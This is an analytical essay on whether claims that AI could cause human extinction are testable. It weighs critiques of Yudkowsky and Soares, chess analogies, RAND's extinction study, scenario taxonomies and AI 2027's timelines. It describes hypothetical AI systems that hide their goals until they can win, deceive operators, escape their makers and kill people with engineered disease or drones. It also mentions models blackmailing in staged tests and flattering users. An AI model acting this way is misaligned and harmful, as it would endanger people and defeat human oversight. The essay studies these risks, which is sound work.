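The most serious fault is that a claim is unfalsifiable, meaning that no possible observation would count against it. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability famous as a standard. Suppose somebody believes that an AI system that misbehaves in tests is showing its true goals, and that one that behaves well is hiding them. Either result then confirms the fear, so the test is pointless. Adding names, dates and places to the claim wouldn't fix the problem. This person needs a result that he would accept as evidence against his theory.

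*The unfalsifiable belief in doomsday superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related accusation against Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They offer a list of alternative routes to extinction, the post complains, so whenever a critic closes one road another appears. But it is no fault to have several routes. If three independent routes each had a 10% chance of ending in extinction, the chance that at least one would do so is

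1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 27%,

and closing one of them would bring it down to 19%. The fault lies with anyone whose estimate never falls, because he replaces every lost route with one that he hadn't thought worth mentioning before.

Many respectable claims are abstract, uncertain or about the future, although critics also object to the extinction claim on these grounds. Physicists use an abstract law to reject designs for perpetual motion machines, without looking for the mistake in each one. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is uncertain, but anyone can check her record over a few hundred days. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead.

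The extinction claim is also specific enough to contradict. Koçak and colleagues compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and language models classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 82% of the pairs, compared with 26% for arguments about AI and human relationships. The two sides disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but rarely about present facts. This suggests that undefined words are not the main problem, at least among experts.

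### The charge of unfalsifiability

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate human work, and they say their critics tell them this will destroy the world. Their reply, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, is aimed at Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It is the fullest version of the charge that the extinction claim can't be tested, and it goes roughly like this:

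1. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about AI trained by methods like today's. Such systems will end up with preferences alien to ours, and once they are more powerful than people they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them.
2. A claim about today's methods should have support in today's systems.
3. The evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares offer from today's systems does not support them, because the bad behaviour is rare and looks human.
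4. When systems behave well, Yudkowsky and Soares discount it, and they have always found new evidence compatible with their theory after the fact.
5. A theory that predicts only what a future superintelligence will do, and nothing testable about earlier systems, is "functionally unfalsifiable".

Barnett and colleagues agree that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof. They also complain that parables and a long fictional story obscure the book's premises. That is a fair criticism of the writing, but it doesn't show that the theory is unclear. S.K., a LessWrong contributor who answered the essay line by line, summarized most of the book's chapters in a sentence or two each, and Barnett and colleagues themselves stated the central thesis in two sentences.

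Barnett and colleagues are right that a claim about today's training methods needs evidence. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum repost of their essay objected that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical, since the dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable. But these arguments rest on premises about what training does to a network, and nobody can establish those by logic alone.

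Both sides argue less well about the evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of misbehaviour, from blackmail in staged tests to gross flattery, and say they are just what one would expect from "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices. S.K. points to the fascination with spirals that several chatbots have developed, which is not a familiar human vice. Neither side said beforehand which behaviour would count as alien, so each can claim the same list, and this part of the argument can't be settled until someone defines the word.

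The question may not need to be settled. Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called alien preferences "a red herring", because a superintelligent human with ordinary selfish preferences would be dangerous too. I think this is the best of the replies, but it drops a claim that Yudkowsky and Soares make.

 A theory that needs only "different from ours" is easier to support, and it is a different theory from the one in the book.

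Barnett and colleagues also contradict themselves. They call the theory unfalsifiable, but they write that it would "most naturally predict" AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely catch any doing so. If so, the theory has made a testable prediction that has done badly, and it can't be unfalsifiable. S.K. replies that no existing model could take over or survive without people, so a plot would gain it nothing. Bensinger and colleagues likewise expect a dangerous system to act nicely until it has a real opportunity. On that reading, both sides expect today's models to behave well, so their good behaviour doesn't favour either side.

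Yudkowsky and Soares then need to explain why bad behaviour should count in their favour. Bensinger and colleagues suggest this is because the first systems to attempt deception will be bad at it. If so, people should catch some clumsy deception now and less later. But successful safety training would also reduce the deception people catch, so researchers would need a way to tell whether a system has stopped deceiving people or become better at it.

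Barnett and colleagues argue against discounting good behaviour by imagining a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. She might be generous or she might be planning to poison everyone, and without specific evidence of murder the second idea is silly. The example works because people have eaten many cookies from coworkers and know how seldom anyone is poisoned. We have no such record for a new kind of mind, especially one whose makers trained it to seem friendly. But the example does weaken one of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments, that most of the possible goals behind friendly behaviour are dangerous. Most of the possible motives for baking might be sinister too, but that wouldn't tell us how common sinister motives are.

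The complaint about explaining everything after the fact is stronger. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models or how easily developers would make them friendly. A commenter under the repost pointed out that researchers had long ago seen AI systems chase their scores in unintended ways, which some people credit Yudkowsky and Soares with predicting. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a reward for moving towards a goal and no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles. A prediction tests a theory only if a rival theory predicts something else, and by the time of the book nobody in the field expected otherwise.

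The same standard is also a problem for Barnett and colleagues. They expect developers to notice and correct problems in each generation of AI, as car and aircraft makers did. Any number of failures fits this view as long as somebody fixes each one, until one occurs that nobody can fix. They don't say how many failures, or how severe a failure, would change their minds.

Barnett and colleagues also attack the theory's main analogy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution acts only on genes, which contain none of what a person learns in life, while gradient descent, the usual training procedure, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think training is more like upbringing, since a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will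 predictably condemn it too. S.K. replies that societies have also condemned extramarital sex, and people still have it. The lending example is about belief and S.K.'s is about behavior, but the worry is that an AI will know the rules and break them. A commenter adds that developers adjust those numbers only through a simple scoring rule, so their control is much coarser than it sounds. Researchers can test this disagreement by training networks and seeing how closely the results match what they wanted, even though they can't test the extinction claim itself.

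The last premise of the charge is therefore correct as a conditional, but it only partly describes the book. Yudkowsky and Soares do make claims about present systems, but they make them loosely and have not committed themselves to results that would count against those claims. This is a good reason to doubt a very confident forecast, but it gives little reason to think the danger is imaginary. S.K. ends by remarking that even a 20% chance of genocide would be too high to accept, which is true, but this defends a more modest claim than the one the essay attacked.

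Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, objects to earlier steps in the argument. In *The Myth of AGI* he blames doomsday scenarios on three mistakes: believing that a machine can have "general" intelligence, attributing desires and a survival instinct to it, and assuming that superior calculation brings unlimited power over the physical world. People do use "general intelligence" loosely, but a system could be lethal without being good at everything. On desires, Bensinger and colleagues mean only that a system keeps steering towards some result, as a chess program does without wanting anything. Mueller's point about power is harder to answer, because being clever is different from being able to get one's way, and the usual reply relies on an analogy.

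### Predicting the result without the moves

An amateur playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can predict that he will lose but not which moves it will make, since he would have to play as well as it does to predict them. *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that as an AI gets smarter, it likewise becomes easier to predict that it will achieve its goals, even as its actions become harder to predict. Bensinger and colleagues quote Stuart Russell, who wrote the most widely used AI textbook, describing the world as "a larger chess board" on which people would eventually lose.

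Someone can reasonably predict an outcome without being able to predict the steps that lead to it. In *Belief in Intelligence*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. Such a prediction is also falsifiable. If he believes that Garry Kasparov is the better player, he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief.

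Yudkowsky also explains that to make these predictions, he has to know that his friend wants to reach the airport and can find the way, and that Kasparov is trying to win. But he and Soares insist that nobody can know what a superintelligence will want. The chess argument therefore supports only the conclusion that a superintelligence would get what it wanted, and it takes another argument to show that people would die. Bensinger and colleagues provide one when they argue that a machine could use up the resources people live on, as in the paper-clip story, and that people might also build a rival machine. That may be right, but chess is no evidence for it, because a chess program's goal already requires its opponent to lose.

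The prediction about Stockfish also rests on an enormous record of games, on rules that never change, and on a measure of strength called the Elo rating. If one player is rated D points below another, the weaker player's expected score is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The amateur who wrote *When do brains beat brawn in chess* had a rating of about 1100, against an estimated 3549 for Stockfish. The gap of 2,449 points gives an expected score of about one in 1.3 million.

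The author then asked how many pieces Stockfish would have to give up for the games to be close. Without its queen, Stockfish lost nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, it won about half. Without one rook, it won roughly twenty in a row before the author managed a draw, and it took the author about thirty more games to win one. The author concluded that a large enough advantage in resources beats any amount of skill, and that a rogue AI that people discovered early might be like Stockfish without a queen, with the world's armies against it.

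Later programs undermined this result. Stockfish plays as if its opponent will always find the best reply, so it doesn't set traps for weak players. The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, another program, trained and tuned versions of it to play with missing pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that a human now needed to be close to International Master strength to break even in fast games against Leela without its queen. At the tournament, Leela played 31 slow games without a rook against people with an average rating of 2166, and won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for a knight. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the slower of the speeds allowed, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong finished ahead, by 20 points to 14.

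So the amateur had measured a weakness of Stockfish rather than a limit on what skill can do. This weakens the argument that humanity is safe because it starts with more resources. But people did much better with time to think. Without a rook, Leela Chess Zero performed about 600 rating points lower in slow games than in fast ones. The project estimates that in slow games, a human rated about 2400 would be an even match for Leela without a rook, and one rated about 2600 would be an even match for Leela without a knight. Nobody can give a similar figure for an AI that starts without an army, a factory or its own power station.

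Some of the support for the chess prediction carries over to a contest for control of the planet. Bensinger and colleagues point out that in Go, AI took about a year to go from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best, so human ability is no natural stopping point, at least in board games. But there is no record of contests for control of the planet, and no rating that measures skill at winning one. The rules aren't fixed either. The chess experimenter thought that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side, while people would control the electricity and the computers. Luck also matters, since a weak backgammon player sometimes beats a champion because of the dice, and a plan to take over the world would have to survive many accidents.

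The chess analogy makes it reasonable to expect that a sufficiently superior opponent would beat us in some way we hadn't thought of. It doesn't show how superior the opponent would have to be, or whether losing would mean extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### The experiment nobody can run

Worried researchers also answer the demand for tests by arguing that the decisive test can't be run safely. Bensinger and colleagues argue that a theory about how a superintelligence will behave "can fundamentally only be tested once", when the system is much smarter than people and sees a real chance to take over. If the theory is wrong, they argue, nobody will survive to correct it. They say safer tests can't settle the question, just as you can't learn whether a candidate would abuse power by giving him power in a board game while he knows you are watching.

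Barnett and colleagues deny that a sharp line separates the time before from the time after. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off like a tool but far too weak to conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can see what goes wrong and fix it. They say developers made language models much more obedient this way between GPT-1 and GPT-5, without any grand solution to alignment.

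The main question is whether failures in the middle stage would resemble the final one. Developers can learn from moderately powerful systems that resist people in small ways and get caught, but if such systems wait until they are sure of winning, developers will spend those years fixing other problems. S.K. cites the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a company improves its models step by step and fails to notice that one of them has gone wrong. The scenario is fiction, so it shows only that this is conceivable. The lack of a final experiment doesn't excuse having no tests at all, because researchers can look for early warning signs in weaker systems and measure how fast AI is moving through the middle stage.

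A safe experiment could not prove that a superintelligence would be harmless, either. This should make both sides less confident, since the impossibility of checking does not justify very high or very low estimates. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. In the discussion under Barnett and colleagues' essay, one sceptic put the chance of a single being dominating all others within ten years below 0.001%, but conceded that this was "just a guess".

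The same sceptic offered to bet. Since a person who bets on extinction can't collect after winning, the two sides worked out terms under which the sceptic would pay $1,000 up front. If the world was still going normally at the end of 2034, the other person would pay back $2,000, adjusted for stock market growth. They had not made the bet final. The event they were discussing was that everyone is dead or that there is "infinite abundance", so the bet would not have distinguished extinction from a very good outcome. A bet on something that should happen earlier, and that only one side expects, would have been more informative.

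### Asteroids and nuclear winter

Nobody can run a trial asteroid impact on the whole Earth either, but the danger from asteroids became checkable. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez and their colleagues proposed that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare on the Earth's surface and common in asteroids. Geologists later identified a huge crater of the right age in Mexico. These findings gave the threat a mechanism and a precedent, but they didn't show when the next such impact would happen.

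Surveys of the sky let astronomers replace a general fear of asteroids with a list of objects and their orbits. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, which are large enough to cause a global disaster, and it reached the target a little over a decade later. None of the ones it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next hundred years. Astronomers can also publicly revise the probability of an impact. In February 2025 the estimated chance that a much smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit the Earth in 2032 rose to about 3%, and within days new observations brought it down to almost nothing.

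AI risk has no equivalent of an asteroid's orbit, and an AI, unlike an asteroid, might behave differently when it is being watched. Nuclear winter is a closer comparison because it is also a predicted catastrophe that involves several steps and that nobody can test by causing it. Burning cities in a nuclear war would produce soot. If enough soot rose into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests around the world.

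In January 1991 the astronomer Carl Sagan, one of the theory's originators, warned that if Iraq set fire to Kuwait's oil wells, the smoke might rise high enough to damage agriculture across South Asia. Iraqi troops lit more than 600 wells. The sky near the fires went dark at midday and the air beneath the smoke cooled, but little of the smoke reached the stratosphere and Asia's harvests were not damaged. Sagan later admitted he had been wrong.

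Critics took this as a failure of the nuclear winter theory itself. Its defenders replied that separate oil fires in a desert are a poor model of a burning city, which would send up a much larger and denser cloud. They may well be right, but their reply would have been more convincing if they had made it before the fires. The fires did show that Sagan's forecast about them was wrong. How much that counted against the larger theory depended on how closely the forecast followed from it, and nobody had agreed on that in advance.

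The theory did better in a later test. In 2017 smoke from wildfires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it many kilometres higher over the following weeks. Some of it stayed there for months, which is one of the steps nuclear winter requires. Volcanic eruptions had already shown that particles at that height can cool the planet and spoil crops. Scientists still disagree about how much soot burning cities would produce and how much of it would rise that high, but those questions are much narrower than whether nuclear winter is a fantasy.

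A prediction of an event that can't be tested can therefore rest on steps that people have tested, and it deserves about as much confidence as the weakest step allows. For AI, those steps include whether training produces goals that nobody intended, whether a system conceals them, and whether it could defeat people who hold most of the resources. The Kuwait fires are a warning about how to test these steps. Before anyone runs the next generation of models, Yudkowsky and Barnett could each write down what they expect from it and which results would count against their views.

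## End-state scenarios: how extinction could happen

Scientists made nuclear winter easier to argue about by writing out the steps from burning cities to failed harvests. An end-state scenario does the same for AI by describing how the final catastrophe could happen, through to the deaths or the permanent loss of control. Many popular answers leave out the last steps. In September 2026, an Axios article on "how AI could kill us all" listed new weapons, a cyberattack that cripples infrastructure and a concentration of power that brings down civilisation, but it did not explain how any of these would kill the last survivors.

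People write scenarios to show that an outcome is possible, to forecast it, or to find out where somebody could stop it. A scenario can succeed at one of these and fail at another. Suppose a hotel's safety officer imagines a fire that starts in the laundry at three in the morning while the night porter is off sick. This scenario is nearly worthless as a forecast, because the hotel will probably never have that exact fire. But it shows that guests could die, and it may lead the officer to a fire door that somebody has chained shut. An insurer can forecast the number of hotel fires next year quite accurately without knowing how to prevent any of them.

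### The RAND study

Sceptics made one of the most careful attempts to work out how AI could kill everyone. In May 2025, RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he found pandemics and nuclear war more worrying than AI, and proposed the study to take the opposing view seriously.

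The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They reasoned that people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. The hypothesis was falsifiable, since a single good scenario would refute it, but the word "conclusively" made it a little harder to refute because no story about the future is conclusive. The team asked only whether AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. They looked at nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate.

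The team considered several ways in which AI might lead to nuclear war. A government could put AI into its chain of command, an AI could deceive the people who have authority to launch, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. But the team thought that some people would survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads. There are too many people in too many places to target, and too few warheads to contaminate all the farmland. The fires would also produce less ash than the asteroid that wiped out the dinosaurs. This comparison is weak evidence that humans would survive, because the asteroid killed most species on Earth, and something much milder might still kill humans, who are large animals and depend on farming. The other points are stronger, and the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons.

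Disease was harder to dismiss. Vermeer imagines a pathogen that kills 99.99% of people. With about eight billion people alive, the number of survivors would be

8,000,000,000 × (1 − 0.9999) = 800,000.

He thinks that a few thousand people could eventually restore the species. To leave only 4,000 alive, a disease would have to kill

1 − (4,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000) = 99.99995%

of humanity, which means sparing 200 times fewer people than the first one did.

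The number of survivors could be higher or lower than 800,000. It could be higher because some people would never catch the disease, either because they live on remote islands or because they isolate themselves in time. It could be lower because many who survived the disease might die afterwards. Spread evenly over the world's population, 800,000 survivors would mean one person in a town of 10,000 and a hundred in a city of a million, with nobody running the water supply. They could live on stored food, but they would have to find one another and start farming before it ran out.

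The RAND team judged that engineered diseases could probably kill nearly everyone who caught them. They thought the main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves. An AI would have to find and kill these people after society had collapsed, when the power stations and data centres it ran on would almost certainly have stopped working. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not determine whether engineered disease was a likely route to extinction and would not rule it out.

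Climate change came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Ordinary warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that releasing a smaller weight of these gases than the plastic people produce each year could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that it was unclear what AI would contribute. A person or government with enough factories and secrecy could in principle do it without AI, so the hazard is real, but the scenario does not show that AI makes it likely.

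Assessing the hazards one at a time also makes extinction look harder than it may be, which the team acknowledged, according to The Sociable. A less lethal disease might be enough if nuclear weapons then hit the places where people had survived, and the few people left would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Even if each of the three hazards probably wouldn't cause extinction alone, somebody might still cause it by combining them.

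### Four requirements

From these cases the team drew up a list of what an AI would need in order to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems that would do the killing, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

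Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of the four would fail. He also thinks somebody could plausibly build one with all four, perhaps by accident.

Each requirement is also a warning sign. People can watch for AI systems that deceive their operators, governments that connect such systems to weapons, and data centres and power plants that need fewer and fewer human workers. Vermeer noted that developers were already trying to make AI more autonomous and had seen it scheme and deceive. The hazards have warning signs too, because a spreading disease makes people ill and gases on that scale would be hard to hide from anyone sampling the air. Vermeer recommends better surveillance for pandemics, limits on the most powerful warming gases, fewer nuclear weapons and more research on AI safety. All of these would be useful even if AI never threatened anyone, since people can start wars and epidemics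 without it.

Vermeer also argues against halting AI development, saying that people should not give up benefits they care about because of a highly uncertain catastrophe. That conclusion doesn't follow from the analysis of warheads and gases. Someone could accept every calculation and still think that a scenario the team could not rule out is a good reason to halt development.

The objective is the most disputed of the four requirements. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios "could happen by accident", whereas Sienicki and Sienicki's central thesis is that catastrophe does not require any intention to harm people. The positions conflict less than they seem to, because Sienicki and Sienicki count irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as catastrophes, and either could happen by accident. But the disagreement about extinction remains, since the machine in the paper-clip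 story kills everyone without intending to harm them.

But people would notice and try to stop it, so an AI seeking only raw materials would have to keep going despite resistance. RAND's requirement looks sound if it is weakened to say that the AI needs a goal it will keep pursuing until nobody is left, whether or not the goal is to kill people. In a case of misuse, a human could supply that goal.

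### If the AI takes control first

A month after the study came out, the Existential Risk Observatory (2025) replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that Vermeer and his colleagues had studied the wrong event. People who seize power seldom do it by killing all their new subjects. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly one in 7,800 of the country's inhabitants. An AI might likewise kill just enough people to end resistance. It might not have to kill anyone if it could manipulate what people believed, or steal money and hire them. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

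This reply largely concedes that killing everyone at once is very hard, and it does not dispute the arithmetic about survivors. But several of RAND's requirements would be easier to meet for an AI that governed openly. It could have people build the robots and power stations that would later replace them, and it could reach remote villages over decades instead of hunting for them during a collapse.

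But the Observatory's argument now rests on two other claims, that an AI could take control and keep it, and that it would then want people dead or at least not mind if they died. One reader complained in the comments that this moved the goalposts, and the post also drew a request for a concrete example. The complaint is only partly fair. The Observatory can say that the danger lies elsewhere, but it then has to defend that claim, which a short post could hardly do. RAND itself takes the first claim seriously. Its *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* calls the risk of losing control "increasingly plausible" and recommends emergency plans, which make sense only if people could sometimes regain control.

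The Dutch example also partly undercuts the argument, because most of the population survived the five-year occupation. The Dutch presumably surrendered because they expected to live, and people who expected to be exterminated would have had little to gain by surrendering. An AI that wanted an easy surrender would therefore have to hide its plans, so it would still need RAND's third requirement, deception. Many regimes have murdered people they already controlled, often with simple weapons, but those regimes wanted to do it. An AI with unlimited time would also need a reason to kill the people it controlled.

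### What other scenarios specify

Unlike RAND's, most scenarios give much more detail on how AI gets into a position to kill people than on how it kills them.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, by a Berkeley AI researcher and a Toronto mathematician (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), is the broadest collection of scenarios. They wrote it because people in policy discussions kept asking "but how?". They separate disasters in which nobody intended to kill from intentional ones, which they sort by whether the intention lay with states, institutions such as companies, individuals or an AI. They count a war that gets out of hand as intentional, by analogy with the legal doctrine that a murderer who also kills bystanders is guilty of murdering them. The five categories cover every possible case by definition, so the list's completeness is no evidence that any of them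 is likely.

Each category comes with a story. In the unintentional one, robots acquire legal rights, do nearly all the work and eventually outvote people. Farmland becomes more profitable for solar panels than for crops, and most of the remaining humans starve. In the story about states, drone fleets follow automatic rules for retaliation, and each border violation triggers a larger response. In the institutional story, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a disease, hoping to bargain with its private vaccine.

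Critch and Tsimerman define omnicide as the killing of "all or almost all humans", so these stories can meet their definition without ending in extinction. The drone war kills "almost all humans". The company's disease kills "most humans", and the company's vaccinated employees would presumably survive. Only the story in which an AI intends the killing clearly ends in extinction. In that story, two AI systems rule over the contented survivors of a war, build an economy that needs no people, and then use the living world, including its people, as raw material.

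The story about individuals leaves out the hardest part. Terrorists rehearse the attack in a simulated world until "they work out all the potential issues", which are the issues RAND studied. In another story, Critch and Tsimerman have most AI research automated in 2025, which did not happen that year. They offered the stories as possibilities to avoid rather than as forecasts, so the missed date matters little. They chose not to discuss how to prevent them, so readers have to look for places to intervene themselves. At least one is obvious in the drone story, where somebody decides to let machines retaliate without asking a person.

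In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a single AI called Sable escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers, and uses an engineered disease to make people dependent on machines. Later, when it no longer needs people, it uses up the planet. The story meets RAND's fourth requirement because Sable has replacements for its maintainers before they are gone. Yudkowsky and Soares say they are predicting only the ending, not the details, so doubts about the disease don't contradict them. The story also doesn't show how likely that ending is, even if a reader finds it convincing.

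*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes a route to extinction that doesn't require any AI to plot against people. Governments and companies look after people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI fills all of those roles better, that reason weakens, and the economy and the state can drift away from human interests. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, published by Imagining the Digital Future, contrasts this with the sudden takeover in *AI 2027* and in the book. Its author, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks humanity could go extinct either way.

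The gradual route explains the loss of power better than it explains the deaths. Governments funded by oil revenue instead of taxes tend to listen less to their citizens, but most of those citizens are alive and fed. For extinction to follow, something like Critch and Tsimerman's vanishing farmland also has to happen everywhere. This route is also harder to stop because it involves no plot, so there may never be a moment when anyone could raise the alarm.

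### *AI 2027* against the calendar

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is the scenario with the most dates. Its writers found claims about the future "frustratingly vague", so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible and aimed for predictive accuracy. In the story, an American company uses AI to speed up its own AI research while China tries to catch up. There are two endings. In the "race" ending, the company keeps racing, and its AI systems pretend to serve people until 2030, when they kill nearly everyone with biological weapons and send drones after the survivors. In the "slowdown" ending, the company slows its work and humanity survives.

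So many dates let people check the scenario while it was still unfolding. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the group behind the scenario found that its quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. It later raised this to about 75%. The story had 33 months to run from publication to the end of 2027. At 65% of the pace those months would take

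33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months,

which leads to the middle of 2029. At 75% they would take 44 months and end in December 2028.

The group's forecasts for the next steps then moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defined the arrival of an automated coder as the point when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly earlier dates again.

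The biggest change came on 10 November. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to its own development five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows AI development. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029.

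So the scenario was behind schedule by one measure and ahead by another. The earlier grading covered many quantities during 2025, while the November comparison covers only how much AI accelerates AI research and depends on one uncertain estimate. METR said it would not be surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. Lifland and colleagues took the middle figure and attributed a speed-up of about 1.7 times to AI. If the overall speed-up were 1.3 times, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times, and the five-month lead might disappear.

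Outside forecasters at FutureSearch studied the group's models in 2025 and thought the scenario seemed far-fetched. They concluded that superhuman coders would take longer to arrive because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. A year later, one of them wrote that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

Anyone who read the title as a firm prediction misread it, though. The authors later explained that 2027 was their most likely single year at publication, and that their median dates were somewhat later. Both can be true. If someone gives 2027 a 15% chance, each later year a little less, and earlier years almost none, then 2027 is the most likely year, but the event will probably come after it.

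The record so far is good evidence that Kokotajlo and his colleagues understand how AI research is speeding up, but much weaker evidence about whether everyone dies. The dates checked so far come before the story splits, so they fit equally well with the ending in which humanity survives and the race ending, in which it doesn't. To favour the race ending, they need evidence about AI systems' goals and whether people can control those systems, which measures of research speed can't provide.

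### Why detail persuades

*AI 2027* is checkable because it is full of events, but each added event also makes the whole story less probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) ≤ P(A),

because every future in which both happen is also a future in which A happens. "AI kills everyone" is therefore at least as probable as "AI kills everyone in 2030 with biological weapons, after a race between America and China". A long chain of uncertain steps can become very improbable even if each step looks likely. Yet many readers will find the longer version easier to believe, because each event seems to explain the next.

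Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this mistake the conjunction fallacy and measured it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). In their best-known experiment, 142 students read about Linda, an outspoken woman who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. The students then chose whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

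Critics have suggested that some students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, in which case their answer made sense. Another experiment avoids this problem and is closer to scenarios about AI. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Each analyst saw only one version, so nobody could have misread one by comparing it with the other. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the invasion and the suspension together.

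Students made the same mistake about disasters. On average, they gave a 2.2% chance to a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance to an earthquake in California that caused such a flood.

The experiments don't quite show that scenarios make people too afraid. The analysts who saw only the suspension may not have thought of Poland, so their figure may have been too low. Tversky and Derek Koehler found a clear case of such an underestimate in 1994. When they asked students how likely it was that a person who had died in the United States had died of natural causes, the average answer was 58%. When they asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. The true figure was about 92%, so spelling out the possibilities made the students' estimates more accurate.

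A scenario could therefore raise a reader's estimate because it showed him a real possibility he had overlooked, or merely because it made a good story. A reader who finishes *AI 2027* can partly check for the second by writing down one probability for the race ending as told and another for extinction from AI by any route. If the second number is smaller than the first, the story has misled him, because the race ending is one of those routes.

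It also helps to ask whether each detail supports the conclusion. The robots in *AI 2027* and in Sable's story do, because the AI needs them before it can do without people. Critch and Tsimerman's statement that robots will make up 2% of the human-shaped figures on city streets makes the scene easier to picture but gives no further reason to expect the deaths.

### Refuting one story

Another objection to telling any story is that readers will refute the story and think they have refuted the danger. Someone may argue persuasively that the drones in *AI 2027* could never find every submarine crew. The race ending would then be wrong as written, but an AI might manage without drones or wait for the submarines to come home. The Observatory similarly objects that Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND examined three hazards and gave no reason why a far more intelligent system would limit itself to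 those.

How much a refutation proves depends on what was wrong with the story. Showing that a weapon wouldn't work rules out only one of several routes to extinction. But if machines could never run power stations, mines and chip factories without people, the stories about Sable, the drones and the AI rulers in Critch and Tsimerman's last story would all fail. The list of requirements may be the most useful part of RAND's study, because critics can use it to find weaknesses that many stories share.

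How much the objection matters also depends on what the scenario is for. If someone offers a single scenario to prove that extinction is possible and it is refuted, they have no proof left, though extinction may still be possible. A forecaster only has to lower the estimate. Someone who wrote the scenario to find out where to intervene should welcome some refutations, because a critic who shows that good disease surveillance would catch the attack in time has identified a defense worth funding.

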